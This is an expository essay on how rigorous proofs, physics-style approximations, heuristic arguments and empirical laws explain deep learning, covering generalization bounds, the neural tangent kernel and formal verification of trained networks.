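# Effective Theory, Heuristic Argument and Rigorous Proof in the Theory of Deep Learning

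## Networks, training and four standards of argument

Deep learning theory is the mathematical study of artificial neural networks, the trainable functions behind most present-day AI. Theorists ask which functions a network can represent, why a simple training procedure finds good ones, and why a trained network gives sensible answers on new data. Theory plays little part in the daily work of practitioners, who still train networks with methods they found largely by trial and error, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

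Theorists also disagree over what counts as a good explanation. Some want proofs. Others calculate as physicists do, with approximations they trust because they match experiments. A smaller group hopes to turn plausible but unproved reasoning into a formal method.

### Networks and training

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). Its input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers that training will set. The simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron, consists of layers of units called neurons. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and adds a constant:

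z_i = b_i + Σ_j W_ij φ(z′_j)

Here z′_j is the corresponding sum for unit j in the layer below, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights W and the constants b, called biases, make up θ. The width n is the number of units in each layer, and the depth L is the number of layers.

Before training, the software draws each weight independently at random, usually from a bell curve (Gaussian distribution) centered on zero with variance proportional to 1/n. This variance keeps signals at a steady size, because a sum of n independent terms grows like √n and the smaller weights cancel that growth. Since the starting weights are random, two runs of the same program can produce different functions. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, therefore aim to calculate the probability distribution over trained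 networks rather than the behavior of any single one.

Training needs a measure of failure, the loss. Given m examples, each an input x_i with its correct answer y_i, the loss is the average

ℒ(θ) = (1/m) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i; θ), y_i)

where ℓ might be the squared difference between the network's answer and the correct one. The gradient ∇ℒ lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter. One step of gradient descent moves every parameter a little way downhill:

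θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η ∇ℒ(θ_t)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice, each step usually uses a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

Training reduces a network's loss on the training examples, but the aim is low error on new data, which theorists define as the average loss over fresh examples from the same source. A network that merely memorized its examples would have a large gap between the two, and classical theory gave reasons to fear this. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, describes two mysteries. The first is that gradient descent often does well even though the loss is nonconvex, meaning that its surface can have many separate valleys, and computer scientists used to dismiss such problems as intractable. The second is that modern networks generalize even though they typically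 have far more parameters than training examples, enough to memorize everything.

### Theorem, formal derivation, heuristic argument, empirical law

A theorem is a statement proved from explicit assumptions. Its conclusion holds whenever the assumptions do, and no experiment is necessary. The theorem does not cover a system that breaks the assumptions even slightly, unless someone proves a further result about how the conclusion degrades. Writers on deep learning do not always use the term this strictly. Zhao's (2026) monograph on the field, *From Approximation to Emergence*, reserves it for statements with fully specified hypotheses and a complete proof, in the text or in the cited literature, and labels everything else a proof sketch, an informal statement or an empirical law.

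A formal derivation is a calculation that matches terms order by order without proving a bound on the terms it drops. The word "formal" refers here to manipulating expressions by rule, and does not mean that the result is rigorous. Roberts and Yaida's central calculation is of this kind. They write the distribution of trained networks as a series in one over the width,

p(f*) = p₀(f*) + p₁(f*)/n + p₂(f*)/n² + …

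where p₀ is the answer for infinite width, and then work out p₁ and stop. They print the algebra in full, and they argue that the size of the corrections depends on the ratio L/n, so that the truncated series should suit networks much wider than they are deep. What a mathematician would miss is a proved inequality for how far the truncated series can be from the truth at, say, n = 1,000. The authors checked their formulas numerically instead, and left the plots out of the book on the grounds that readers can easily repeat the check.

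A heuristic argument is an estimate that assumes no relevant structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and that changes when someone points out more. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates this with prime numbers. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are treated as independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes x and x + 2 up to N. Accounting for known facts about divisibility (for example, if x is odd then so is x + 2) raises the estimate by about 30 percent. The same reasoning gives the same first estimate for x and x + 1, which is reasonable until someone points out that one of any two neighboring numbers is even, and then fails completely. A heuristic argument also gives a reason to expect a particular count, unlike counting primes up to a million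 and extrapolating.

An empirical law is a regularity found by measurement and used without a derivation. The best-known examples in deep learning are scaling laws, in which the loss at the end of training falls as a power of the computation, the data or the number of parameters. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that these laws have held over many orders of magnitude, so researchers can predict the final loss of a large training run before paying for it. Researchers are still revising the exact form of the laws.

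The grounds for believing a statement can improve over time while the statement stays the same. In the 1790s Gauss guessed from tables that the density of primes near N is about 1/ln N, which made the formula an empirical law. Christiano and colleagues show how to reach it by a heuristic argument. Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin proved it in 1896.

### Worst case and average case

A worst-case claim holds for every allowed instance of a problem, while an average-case claim holds for typical instances or for the average over a stated distribution. As Roughgarden explains, a good worst-case guarantee means the user doesn't need to know which inputs will occur, and it is often easier to prove than an average-case one. But worst-case analysis can be badly misleading about performance in practice. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for optimizing under linear constraints, routinely handles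 problems with millions of variables, yet in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems on which it takes exponential time. The ellipsoid method, another algorithm for the same task, has a far better worst-case guarantee but performs much worse in practice.

The conclusions of average-case analysis depend on the chosen distribution. Roughgarden warns in his companion chapter *Distributional Analysis* (2020) that a designer can overfit an algorithm to one distributional assumption. Average-case analysis is also a poor guide when an adversary picks the input.

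Learning theory often combines worst-case and average-case claims in one statement. A classical probably approximately correct (PAC) generalization bound covers every possible source of data, which is a worst-case claim, but it holds only with high probability over the random draw of training examples. Physicists have long objected to the worst-case part. According to the review *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019), such bounds give no useful figure for networks with many more parameters than examples. But the choice between worst case and average case is separate from the choice between proof and approximation. Mathematicians prove many average-case theorems, for instance about networks with random Gaussian weights.

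### Correct mathematics and fitting assumptions

Disputes about rigor tend to merge the question of whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions with the question of whether those assumptions fit the system somebody wants to understand. A proof establishes that the conclusion follows, but not that the assumptions fit.

The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) gives several cases in which a mathematical result fits real networks poorly or has not been shown to fit them. An influential line of work compared the loss of a deep network to the energy of a spin glass, a disordered magnet, and concluded that bad local minima become exponentially rare in high dimensions. The comparison requires certain variables to be independent, which nobody has verified for networks in practical use. A theorem rules out bad local minima in deep linear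 networks, which lack the nonlinear function φ, but it covers only squared loss and not cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the eigenvalues of certain random matrices built from independent samples, but measurements show that the eigenvalue distributions of trained networks' curvature matrices have heavier tails than the law predicts.

A result can also be correct and fit the system but still be too loose to use, as Zhao remarks of some generalization bounds. Looseness is easy to see, because a bound of 300 percent on an error rate is clearly useless, but the formula usually doesn't show whether a result fits the system.

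Deep learning has an advantage over most sciences because the equations of a neural network are in its code, whereas a physicist has to guess which equations govern a material. Nguyen concludes that prediction is limited mainly by how intelligible these systems are, and less by a mismatch between theory and reality. That seems right for the architecture, the update rule and the initial weights, which are independent because the software draws them independently. It does not extend to the data, whose distribution nobody can write down, or to the trained weights, which depend on the data and on each other.

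### An example with random signs

A small calculation shows how much each of the two questions can matter. We add 10,000 signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and calculate the probability that the sum is at least 400 or at most −400.

Suppose first that the signs are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem of 1963 about sums of independent bounded quantities, gives for N signs and a threshold t

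P(|S| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/2N)

With t = 400 and N = 10,000, the right-hand side is 2e⁻⁸, or about 67 in 100,000. The Gaussian approximation replaces the sum with a bell curve of the same variance. Its standard deviation is √10,000 = 100, so 400 is four standard deviations out, and the chance of landing at least that far away is about 6.3 in 100,000. The exact figure, found by counting combinations, is about 6.6 in 100,000. The approximation is off by some 4 percent, while the proved bound is about ten times too high. The usual rigorous bound on the approximation's error, the Berry–Esseen theorem, doesn't help much here, because it allows an error of roughly 0.005 in each tail, more than a hundred times the probability being estimated.

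Now suppose that each pair of signs has correlation 0.01, so that any two of them agree 50.5 percent of the time instead of 50. The variance of the sum gains a contribution from every pair:

10,000 + 10,000 × 9,999 × 0.01 = 1,009,900

The standard deviation rises from 100 to about 1,005, so 400 is well within the ordinary range, and the Gaussian estimate becomes about 69 percent. Dropping independence changed the answer by a factor of about 11,000, compared with a factor of ten for choosing the approximation over the bound. Hoeffding's theorem is still true, but it no longer applies because it requires independence.

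The 69 percent figure is also based on an assumption, that the sum is still roughly Gaussian. Pairwise correlations do not guarantee this, as the last two rows of the table show.

| What is true of the signs | Method | Chance that the sum reaches 400 in size |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Hoeffding's bound | at most 6.7 in 10,000 |
| Independent | Gaussian approximation | 6.3 in 100,000 |
| Independent | exact count | 6.6 in 100,000 |
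| Every pair has correlation 0.01 | Gaussian approximation | 69 percent |
| With probability 1 in 100 all signs are equal; otherwise they are independent | direct calculation | about 1 percent |
| All signs lean 55 to 45 the same way, in a random direction | direct calculation | nearly 100 percent |

In both of the last two cases, every pair has correlation exactly 0.01. From this correlation alone, one can prove only that the chance is between just under 0.9 percent and 100 percent. The figure of 69 percent comes from presuming that the signs have no further structure, so it rests on a heuristic argument, and learning of either mechanism would be a reason to replace it.

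Measuring the sum would have revealed the problem, because its typical size is about 1,000, while independence predicts about 100. This takes far fewer observations than detecting a correlation of 0.01 in a single pair, which requires about 40,000 joint observations.

The sum inside a unit of a neural network has the same form, with n terms in place of 10,000 signs. The weights are independent by construction before training, but training adjusts them all in response to the same data. Roberts and Yaida's main objection to the infinite-width limit is that it removes the small correlations between neurons that training would amplify, along with the network's ability to learn new internal representations of its input.

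### Who holds which view

Ren's thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) divides the field into "math-like" and "physics-like" theory. Proof-minded learning theorists, on the math-like side, want guarantees under stated conditions and accept that the conditions may be idealized. The machine learning theorists Kearns and Roth (2026) report in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* that AI can now write rigorous proofs from high-level sketches. This makes correct proofs easier to produce, but does little by itself to make their assumptions fit real networks.

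Physicists and the related "learning mechanics" group around Simon and colleagues prefer accurate average-case predictions to rigorous worst-case bounds, and use experiments to judge whether an approximation is good enough. Ren leans the same way, noting that theorists often analyze training that runs to convergence, whereas practitioners stop early, and that new methods for fine-tuning language models appear faster than anyone can prove guarantees for them. Ren still regards both kinds of theory as essential, and Simon and colleagues call the statistical tradition complementary to their own.

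The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper, takes a third position. Its researchers accept that most questions about a complicated system will never be settled by proof, but they do not want to rely on experiment alone. They are looking for a "heuristic estimator", a procedure that would take the arguments found so far, including proofs, and return a best guess that later arguments can overturn.

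## The case for theorems about training and generalization

Mathematicians value proofs partly because anyone who trusts a theorem can build on it without redoing the work. Trying to prove a claim also often reveals an unstated condition. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof that a convergent sum of continuous functions is continuous, and five years later Niels Henrik Abel pointed out that certain sums of sine waves are exceptions. Cauchy's argument needed the error to shrink at all points together, a condition now called uniform convergence. Learning theorists later used the same name for their most common kind of bound.

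### The Jaffe–Quinn debate

*Theoretical mathematics* (Jaffe and Quinn, 1993) is the best-known modern warning about doing mathematics without proof. String theorists such as Edward Witten were then using physical reasoning to make mathematical claims, and some mathematicians had begun to imitate them. Jaffe and Quinn compared proof to experiment in the natural sciences, because people use both to check speculation and often discover something unexpected in the process. They recalled that the Italian school of algebraic geometry collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation. They also complained that William Thurston had never fully published the proof of a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces.

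In several of Jaffe and Quinn's examples, including Thurston's, the unproved claims seemed to be right. They worried that once someone had taken full credit for a result, other people would gain little by supplying the missing proof and would leave the area. Jaffe and Quinn wanted authors to write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" for unproved claims, and to share the credit with whoever eventually proved them.

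Thurston replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that the aim of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems are only part of it. Early in his career he had published respectable proofs about foliations, another topic in geometry, and people left that field too, partly because his papers were hard to absorb. He didn't want weaker standards of proof, but he thought that reliability came mainly from people thinking critically about ideas, and less from checking formal arguments. He was also defending his own work, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out. Atiyah agreed in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994) that authors should separate proof from heuristics, but he found the tone "authoritarian". He argued that new fields need a "buccaneering style" at first, and that mathematics would have been poorer without Euler's careless use of divergent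 series.

Thurston had cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), pointed out that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993. The proof did have a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994, so the experts were right to believe the result and it was also right to insist on checking the details.

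Jaffe and Quinn did not direct their warning at physicists doing physics, who can check their claims by experiment. Deep learning theorists can do the same, and their experiments are unusually cheap. The case for proof is therefore strongest for claims that no experiment can settle, such as claims about every possible source of data.

### Uniform convergence

Let ê(h) be the fraction of m training examples that a classifier h gets wrong, and e(h) its error rate on new data from the same source. For a classifier chosen before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality gives

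P(|ê(h) − e(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

Training chooses h by looking at the data, so the inequality doesn't apply to a trained network. A uniform-convergence bound gets around this by covering every classifier that training could have chosen. If there are |H| of them, the chance that at least one is off by ε or more is at most |H| times the right-hand side above. Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives a theorem: with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class H satisfies

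|ê(h) − e(h)| ≤ √[(ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

The theorem requires independent examples and a class fixed in advance, and nothing else.

One example is a network with one hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 parameters, trained on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. If each parameter takes 32 bits, there are 2 to the power 15 million possible networks, and ln |H| is about 10.4 million. The bound is then √(10,400,000/110,000), or about 9.7. Theorists call this bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With one bit per parameter, the bound is still 1.7. With 32 bits, it would fall below 1 only with more than 5.2 million training images, and it would reach 10 percent at around 520 million. The trained network gets 1.8 percent of new images wrong.

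### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether the networks are much simpler than crude counting suggests. They replaced the labels of training images with random ones and kept the network and training settings the same. The images came from CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the network was a version of Inception with 1,649,402 parameters.

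| Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The second network had memorized its examples and was guessing on new ones. Any bound that depends only on the network class and the number of examples must give the same value for both networks. The true gap for random labels is 90 percentage points, so that value must be at least about 90, which is useless for the network that learned something. If the effective class were simple, training error on random labels would have been high, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains.

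A standard measure of a class's capacity, Rademacher complexity, runs into the same problem directly. It is the average, over random signs σ_i, of the best match that any member of the class achieves:

R(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/m) Σ_i σ_i h(x_i) ]

A class that can fit any random signs has R(H) close to 1, the largest possible value for outputs of ±1. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment above without explicit regularization, such as penalties on large weights. Adding a weight penalty and randomly cropped images raised accuracy on true labels only to 89.05 percent, so these techniques help but aren't the main reason the network generalizes.

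Theorists had been too pessimistic before. In 1992 Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat argued from the classical bias-variance trade-off that neural networks would be inadequate for hard perception problems, as the blog post *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* recounts. The mathematics of the trade-off is sound for many models, but it was a poor guide to neural networks.

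### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound doesn't charge equally for every network in the class. The theorist chooses a probability distribution P over parameters before seeing the data (the prior) and a second distribution Q afterwards. The bound concerns a randomized network, which draws its parameters afresh from Q for each prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

kl(ê(Q) ‖ e(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)] / (m − 1)

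Here ê(Q) and e(Q) are the average training error and true error of networks drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q has moved from P, and the small kl on the left is the same measure for two error rates:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If many networks near the trained one work almost as well, Q can be broad, and a broad Q has a smaller penalty because it isn't concentrated on one network.

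Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, applied this to the 600-unit network above. They centered P on the random starting weights and Q near the trained ones, then adjusted Q by gradient descent to minimize the bound. The divergence was 5,144. With m = 55,000 and δ = 0.025, the right-hand side is (5,144 + 14.6)/54,999, or about 0.094. The randomized network's training error was 2.8 percent, and the largest true error compatible with these figures is 16.1 percent. The measured test error was 3.4 percent.

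According to *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), these were the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks. On random labels the method gave a bound of 1.35, which is vacuous, as it should be. But the guarantee applies to the network with noise added to its weights, not to the original network. Held-out data is also a better way to certify a network, since 10,000 held-out images give a rigorous upper bound only about half a percentage point above the observed error. The PAC-Bayes bound is interesting because it is computed from the training data alone and suggests a reason for good generalization, namely that the solution sits in a large region of similar solutions.

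### Nagarajan and Kolter's counterexample

Other theorists responded to the random-label experiment by shrinking the class H. A bound need only cover the networks that gradient descent finds, which might all have, for example, weights close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked several such bounds on five-layer networks trained on MNIST one image at a time. Multiplying the number of training examples by ten cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of nearly 5. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

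They then proved that in some cases no shrinking is enough. In their simplest example the classifier is linear. Each input has a signal part, which depends on its label y = ±1, and a noise part with far more dimensions than there are training examples. The signal is 2yu for a fixed vector u of squared length 1/m, and the noise is Gaussian with squared length about 32. One step of gradient descent per example, starting from zero, gives weights 2mu on the signal, and on the noise it gives the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. The score y·h(x), which is positive when the classifier is right, then comes out as follows:

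- about 4 on a new example, whose noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise weights;
- about 4 + 32 = 36 on a training example;
- about 4 − 32 = −28 on a training example with its noise reversed.

So the classifier is right on nearly all new data but wrong on every example in the reversed training set. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform-convergence bound can exclude a fraction δ of possible datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, and here each classifier has its own bad dataset. Even if H contains only classifiers that the algorithm produces, all with error below ε, the bound is at least 1 − ε.

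Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behavior in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two concentric spheres. Their theorem covers two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions, and they showed that PAC-Bayes bounds fail in the same settings. The theorem does not rule out success when training includes explicit regularization. They conjecture that bounds for modified networks, such as the one with noisy weights, work because the modification suppresses the part of the weights that memorizes noise. The forum post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* calls their result and the random-label experiment "genuinely damning" for the older bounds. That seems fair, but their result also shows the value of proof, because their experiments only showed that particular bounds failed and a theorem was needed to exclude every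 bound of that type.

### Bounds for language models

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi and colleagues (2023) applied the counting argument to compressed networks. In the 55,000-image example, counting would have given a bound below 1 if each network in the class fit in fewer than about 159,000 bits. They trained a model with the GPT-2 architecture so that a small set of numbers determined all its learned weights. This let them guarantee that the model's top guess for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is wrong at most 96.17 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for random guessing. They also bounded its bits per token, a measure of how badly it predicts text, at 12.09, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The bound for the uncompressed model was 65.37.

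*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its generalization bound on the number of active features in a dictionary that describes the model's internal activity, instead of on the parameter count. The table lists its results alongside Dziugaite and Roy's.

| Bound | Network | Guaranteed | Measured | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | 600 hidden units, two-class MNIST | 16.1% error | 3.4% | 50% |
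| *Sparse Semantic Dimension* | GPT-2 Small | 14.84 bits | 7.37 bits | 15.62 bits |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension* | Gemma-2B | 13.60 bits | 6.43 bits | 17.97 bits |

A model that chose evenly among 29,000 tokens would have a loss of 14.84 bits, and a loss of 7.37 bits is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 165. These bounds used 200,000 calibration samples; with 32,000, the GPT-2 bound became vacuous again. Lotfi and colleagues' older figure is lower, though for a differently trained model, so it is hard to see steady progress toward tight bounds on whole language models.

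Bounds are easier to get when there are fewer options to choose from. If the model is fixed and someone selects only a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000, ln |H| is about 216. With δ = 0.05, the uniform-convergence formula then gives a gap of at most 33 percentage points from 1,000 examples. With only 100 examples the bound is vacuous, which is why *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses PAC-Bayes bounds with more informative priors. Among other recent papers, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers reinforcement learning, and *Bound to Disagree* (2026) derives bounds using substitute models that are easier to certify.

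### The neural tangent kernel

None of these bounds explains why gradient descent reaches a low training loss. The best-known theorems on that question use the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

Take the loss to be half the squared error, averaged over the m examples, and write r_i = f(x_i; θ) − y_i for the error on example i. If the steps are very small, the parameters move continuously downhill:

dθ/dt = −(1/m) Σ_i r_i ∇f(x_i; θ)

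By the chain rule, the error on example j changes at the rate ∇f(x_j; θ) · dθ/dt, so

dr_j/dt = −(1/m) Σ_i K(x_j, x_i) r_i, where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

K is the NTK. So far the calculation is exact, but K changes as θ does. Now replace the network with its linearization around the starting parameters θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient of this function is the same at every θ, so K stays fixed. The equation then has the solution r(t) = exp(−Kt/m) r(0), where K is the m × m matrix of kernel values on the training inputs. If the smallest eigenvalue λ of K is positive, the errors shrink at least as fast as exp(−λt/m), and the loss goes to zero.

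Wide networks stay close to their linearization during training. A network with one hidden layer of width n computes f(x) = (1/√n) Σ_r a_r φ(w_r · x). The gradient with respect to each weight vector w_r has a factor 1/√n, so each vector moves a distance of order 1/√n. Together, these n small movements can still change the output by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. But each hidden unit responds to its inputs almost as it did at the start, and K hardly changes. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that K becomes constant in the limit of infinite width.

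Du, Zhai, Póczos and Singh proved a version for finite width and finite steps in the same year. They assumed inputs of length 1, no two of them parallel, bounded labels, fixed random output weights and a sufficiently small learning rate (an assumption that practical training often breaks, as a later section explains). With probability at least 1 − δ, gradient descent brings the training loss to zero at an exponential rate if the width is at least a constant times

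m⁶ / (λ⁴ δ³)

where λ now refers to the infinite-width kernel. For 55,000 examples, m⁶ alone is about 3 × 10²⁸, whereas Dziugaite and Roy's network fitted its data with 600 units. Later papers reduced the power of m considerably.

The theorem assumes nothing about the labels beyond their size, so it also covers random labels and explains part of what Zhang and colleagues saw. To separate memorizing from learning, Arora, Du and colleagues added a generalization bound in 2019 that does depend on the labels. The bound is roughly √(2yᵀK⁻¹y/m), where y is the list of training labels and K is again the infinite-width kernel. It is typically 2 or more for random labels of ±1, and smaller when the labels follow patterns that are easy to learn with the kernel.

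### Theorems on feature learning

The main objection to these results, which Roberts and Yaida raise against infinite width, is that the network learns no new features. Its training amounts to linear regression on a fixed set of random features, and practical networks often do better than their own tangent kernels. Zhao therefore treats such theorems as possible explanations of convergence but not of feature learning.

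Theorists responded by proving results about other limits. If the factor in front of the sum is 1/n instead of 1/√n, and the learning rate grows to match, each weight vector moves a distance that does not shrink with width. In this "mean-field" limit, the network's state is a probability distribution over hidden units that evolves according to a deterministic equation. Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that, for suitable networks with one hidden layer and a sufficiently spread-out starting distribution, if the evolution converges, it converges to a global minimum of the loss. The theorem gives no convergence rate and no bound on the width required. Greg Yang's Tensor Programs later extended rigorous infinite-width limits with feature learning to deep networks, and led to the scaling rules known as µP.

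*Maybe I was too harsh* credits this line of work with cumulative progress but notes that it doesn't address the generalization puzzle. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi came closer to addressing it in 2022. They considered inputs with d coordinates and a target that is a polynomial of degree p in only r directions. Methods with a fixed kernel need on the order of d^p examples. Under a condition that makes the relevant directions visible in the gradient, a two-layer network can learn those directions and needs only about d²r + dr^p examples. With d = 1,000, r = 2 and p = 4, that is roughly 2 million examples instead of a trillion, ignoring constants. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and an unusual training schedule, with one large step on the hidden layer before the output layer is trained. It shows that gradient descent can need far fewer examples when it learns features, but experiments are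 needed to measure how much of this gain carries over to photographs or text.

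## The case for proving properties of a trained network

The theorems of the previous section need assumptions about the data or about how training proceeds. Once training ends, the weights are fixed numbers, and a theorem can be about the one function they define. It might state that a classifier gives the same answer for a certain photograph under any change that alters each pixel by at most 1/255 of the full brightness range. Such a theorem needs no assumption about width, learning rate or the source of the data, so nobody can object that real training violates its assumptions.

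Testing can refute a claim like this but not prove it, because there are too many altered photographs to test them all. Verification software instead works with whole sets of inputs.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out a lowest and a highest possible value for each unit, layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden units that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

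z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 2, and y must lie between 0 and 4. The true maximum is 2. For y to reach 4, x₂ would have to be 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second. The intervals allow this because they record the range of each unit but not how the units depend on each other.

The bound of 4 is loose but sound. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that soundness means the computed set contains every true output. A sound method never certifies a false property, though it may fail to prove a true one.

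The intervals usually get looser with depth. If a network applies the map from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) twice, without any ReLU, the result is (2x₁, 2x₂). The true values reach 2, but the intervals reach 4. Every two layers double this ratio, so after 20 layers the intervals are 1,024 times too wide. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) found exceptions among recurrent models, which read a text one token at a time. In those where each step multiplies the model's memory by nonnegative numbers, the intervals got no looser from step to step. The method could even certify larger input changes as the changed token moved from 1 to 1,024 tokens back, because distant tokens matter less.

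Better methods keep track of the dependence between units. One uses zonotopes, sets in which, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes, every unit is a linear expression in the same shared variables. Another, called CROWN, replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. Between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never more than z/2 + 1, so

y ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

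Here x₂ cancels, which it could not do with the intervals. The remaining error comes from the lines, which lie above the ReLU for most values of z.

Branch-and-bound removes this error by splitting the problem into cases. If z₁ and z₂ are both positive, then y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, y equals x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, y = 0. These four cases prove that the maximum is exactly 2. But 30 units that could each be positive or negative may produce more than a billion cases, so verifiers compute a bound first and split only where it is too loose to settle the question. In the example, they can prove that y ≤ 3 without splitting, but they have to split to prove that y ≤ 2.5.

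### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers compare these programs every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 problems, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

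| Network | Property | Parameters | Time limit | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | stability | 275 | about 30 seconds | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | correct turn advice | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | same answer after small pixel changes | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | same answer after small pixel changes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
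| VGG16 image classifier | same answer after changes to one or more pixels | 138 million | about 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16 but were much harder to verify, partly because transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear function. The choice of problems also matters, since some of the VGG16 problems alter only a single pixel, and the transformer set excludes problems that a simple method could solve.

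Branching makes a large difference. An entry called SuperSimple, which uses linear bounds without branching, proved 54 of the 139 true properties of the ACAS Xu networks, while the winner proved all 139.

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, but a false claim of proof would probably go unnoticed there because the proposers had filtered out nearly all the problems with known counterexamples. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas networks run with rounding. The organizers hope to eventually require proofs that separate software can check.

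Researchers have so far verified only parts of language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the simplified networks that researchers substitute for pieces of a language model to interpret it. They bounded how far each substitute could differ from the original piece when words are replaced with synonyms. Verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so Ladner and Althoff treated each layer separately instead of carrying one set of inputs through all the layers. In GPT-2, an early language model, the bounds were worse in later layers. Attacks also found larger real differences there, so looseness in the bounds was not the only cause.

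### Compact proofs for a small transformer

Most of these results concern inputs close to a given one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs and tests whether understanding the network makes the proof shorter.

The researchers trained transformers with one layer and one attention head to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. An attention head gives each position in the input a weight and combines information from the positions in proportion to their weights. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so the researchers could check every one. They trained 151 networks from different random seeds, and the average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

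The weights show that all the networks use the same method. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller number, so the largest number dominates, and the head copies it to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

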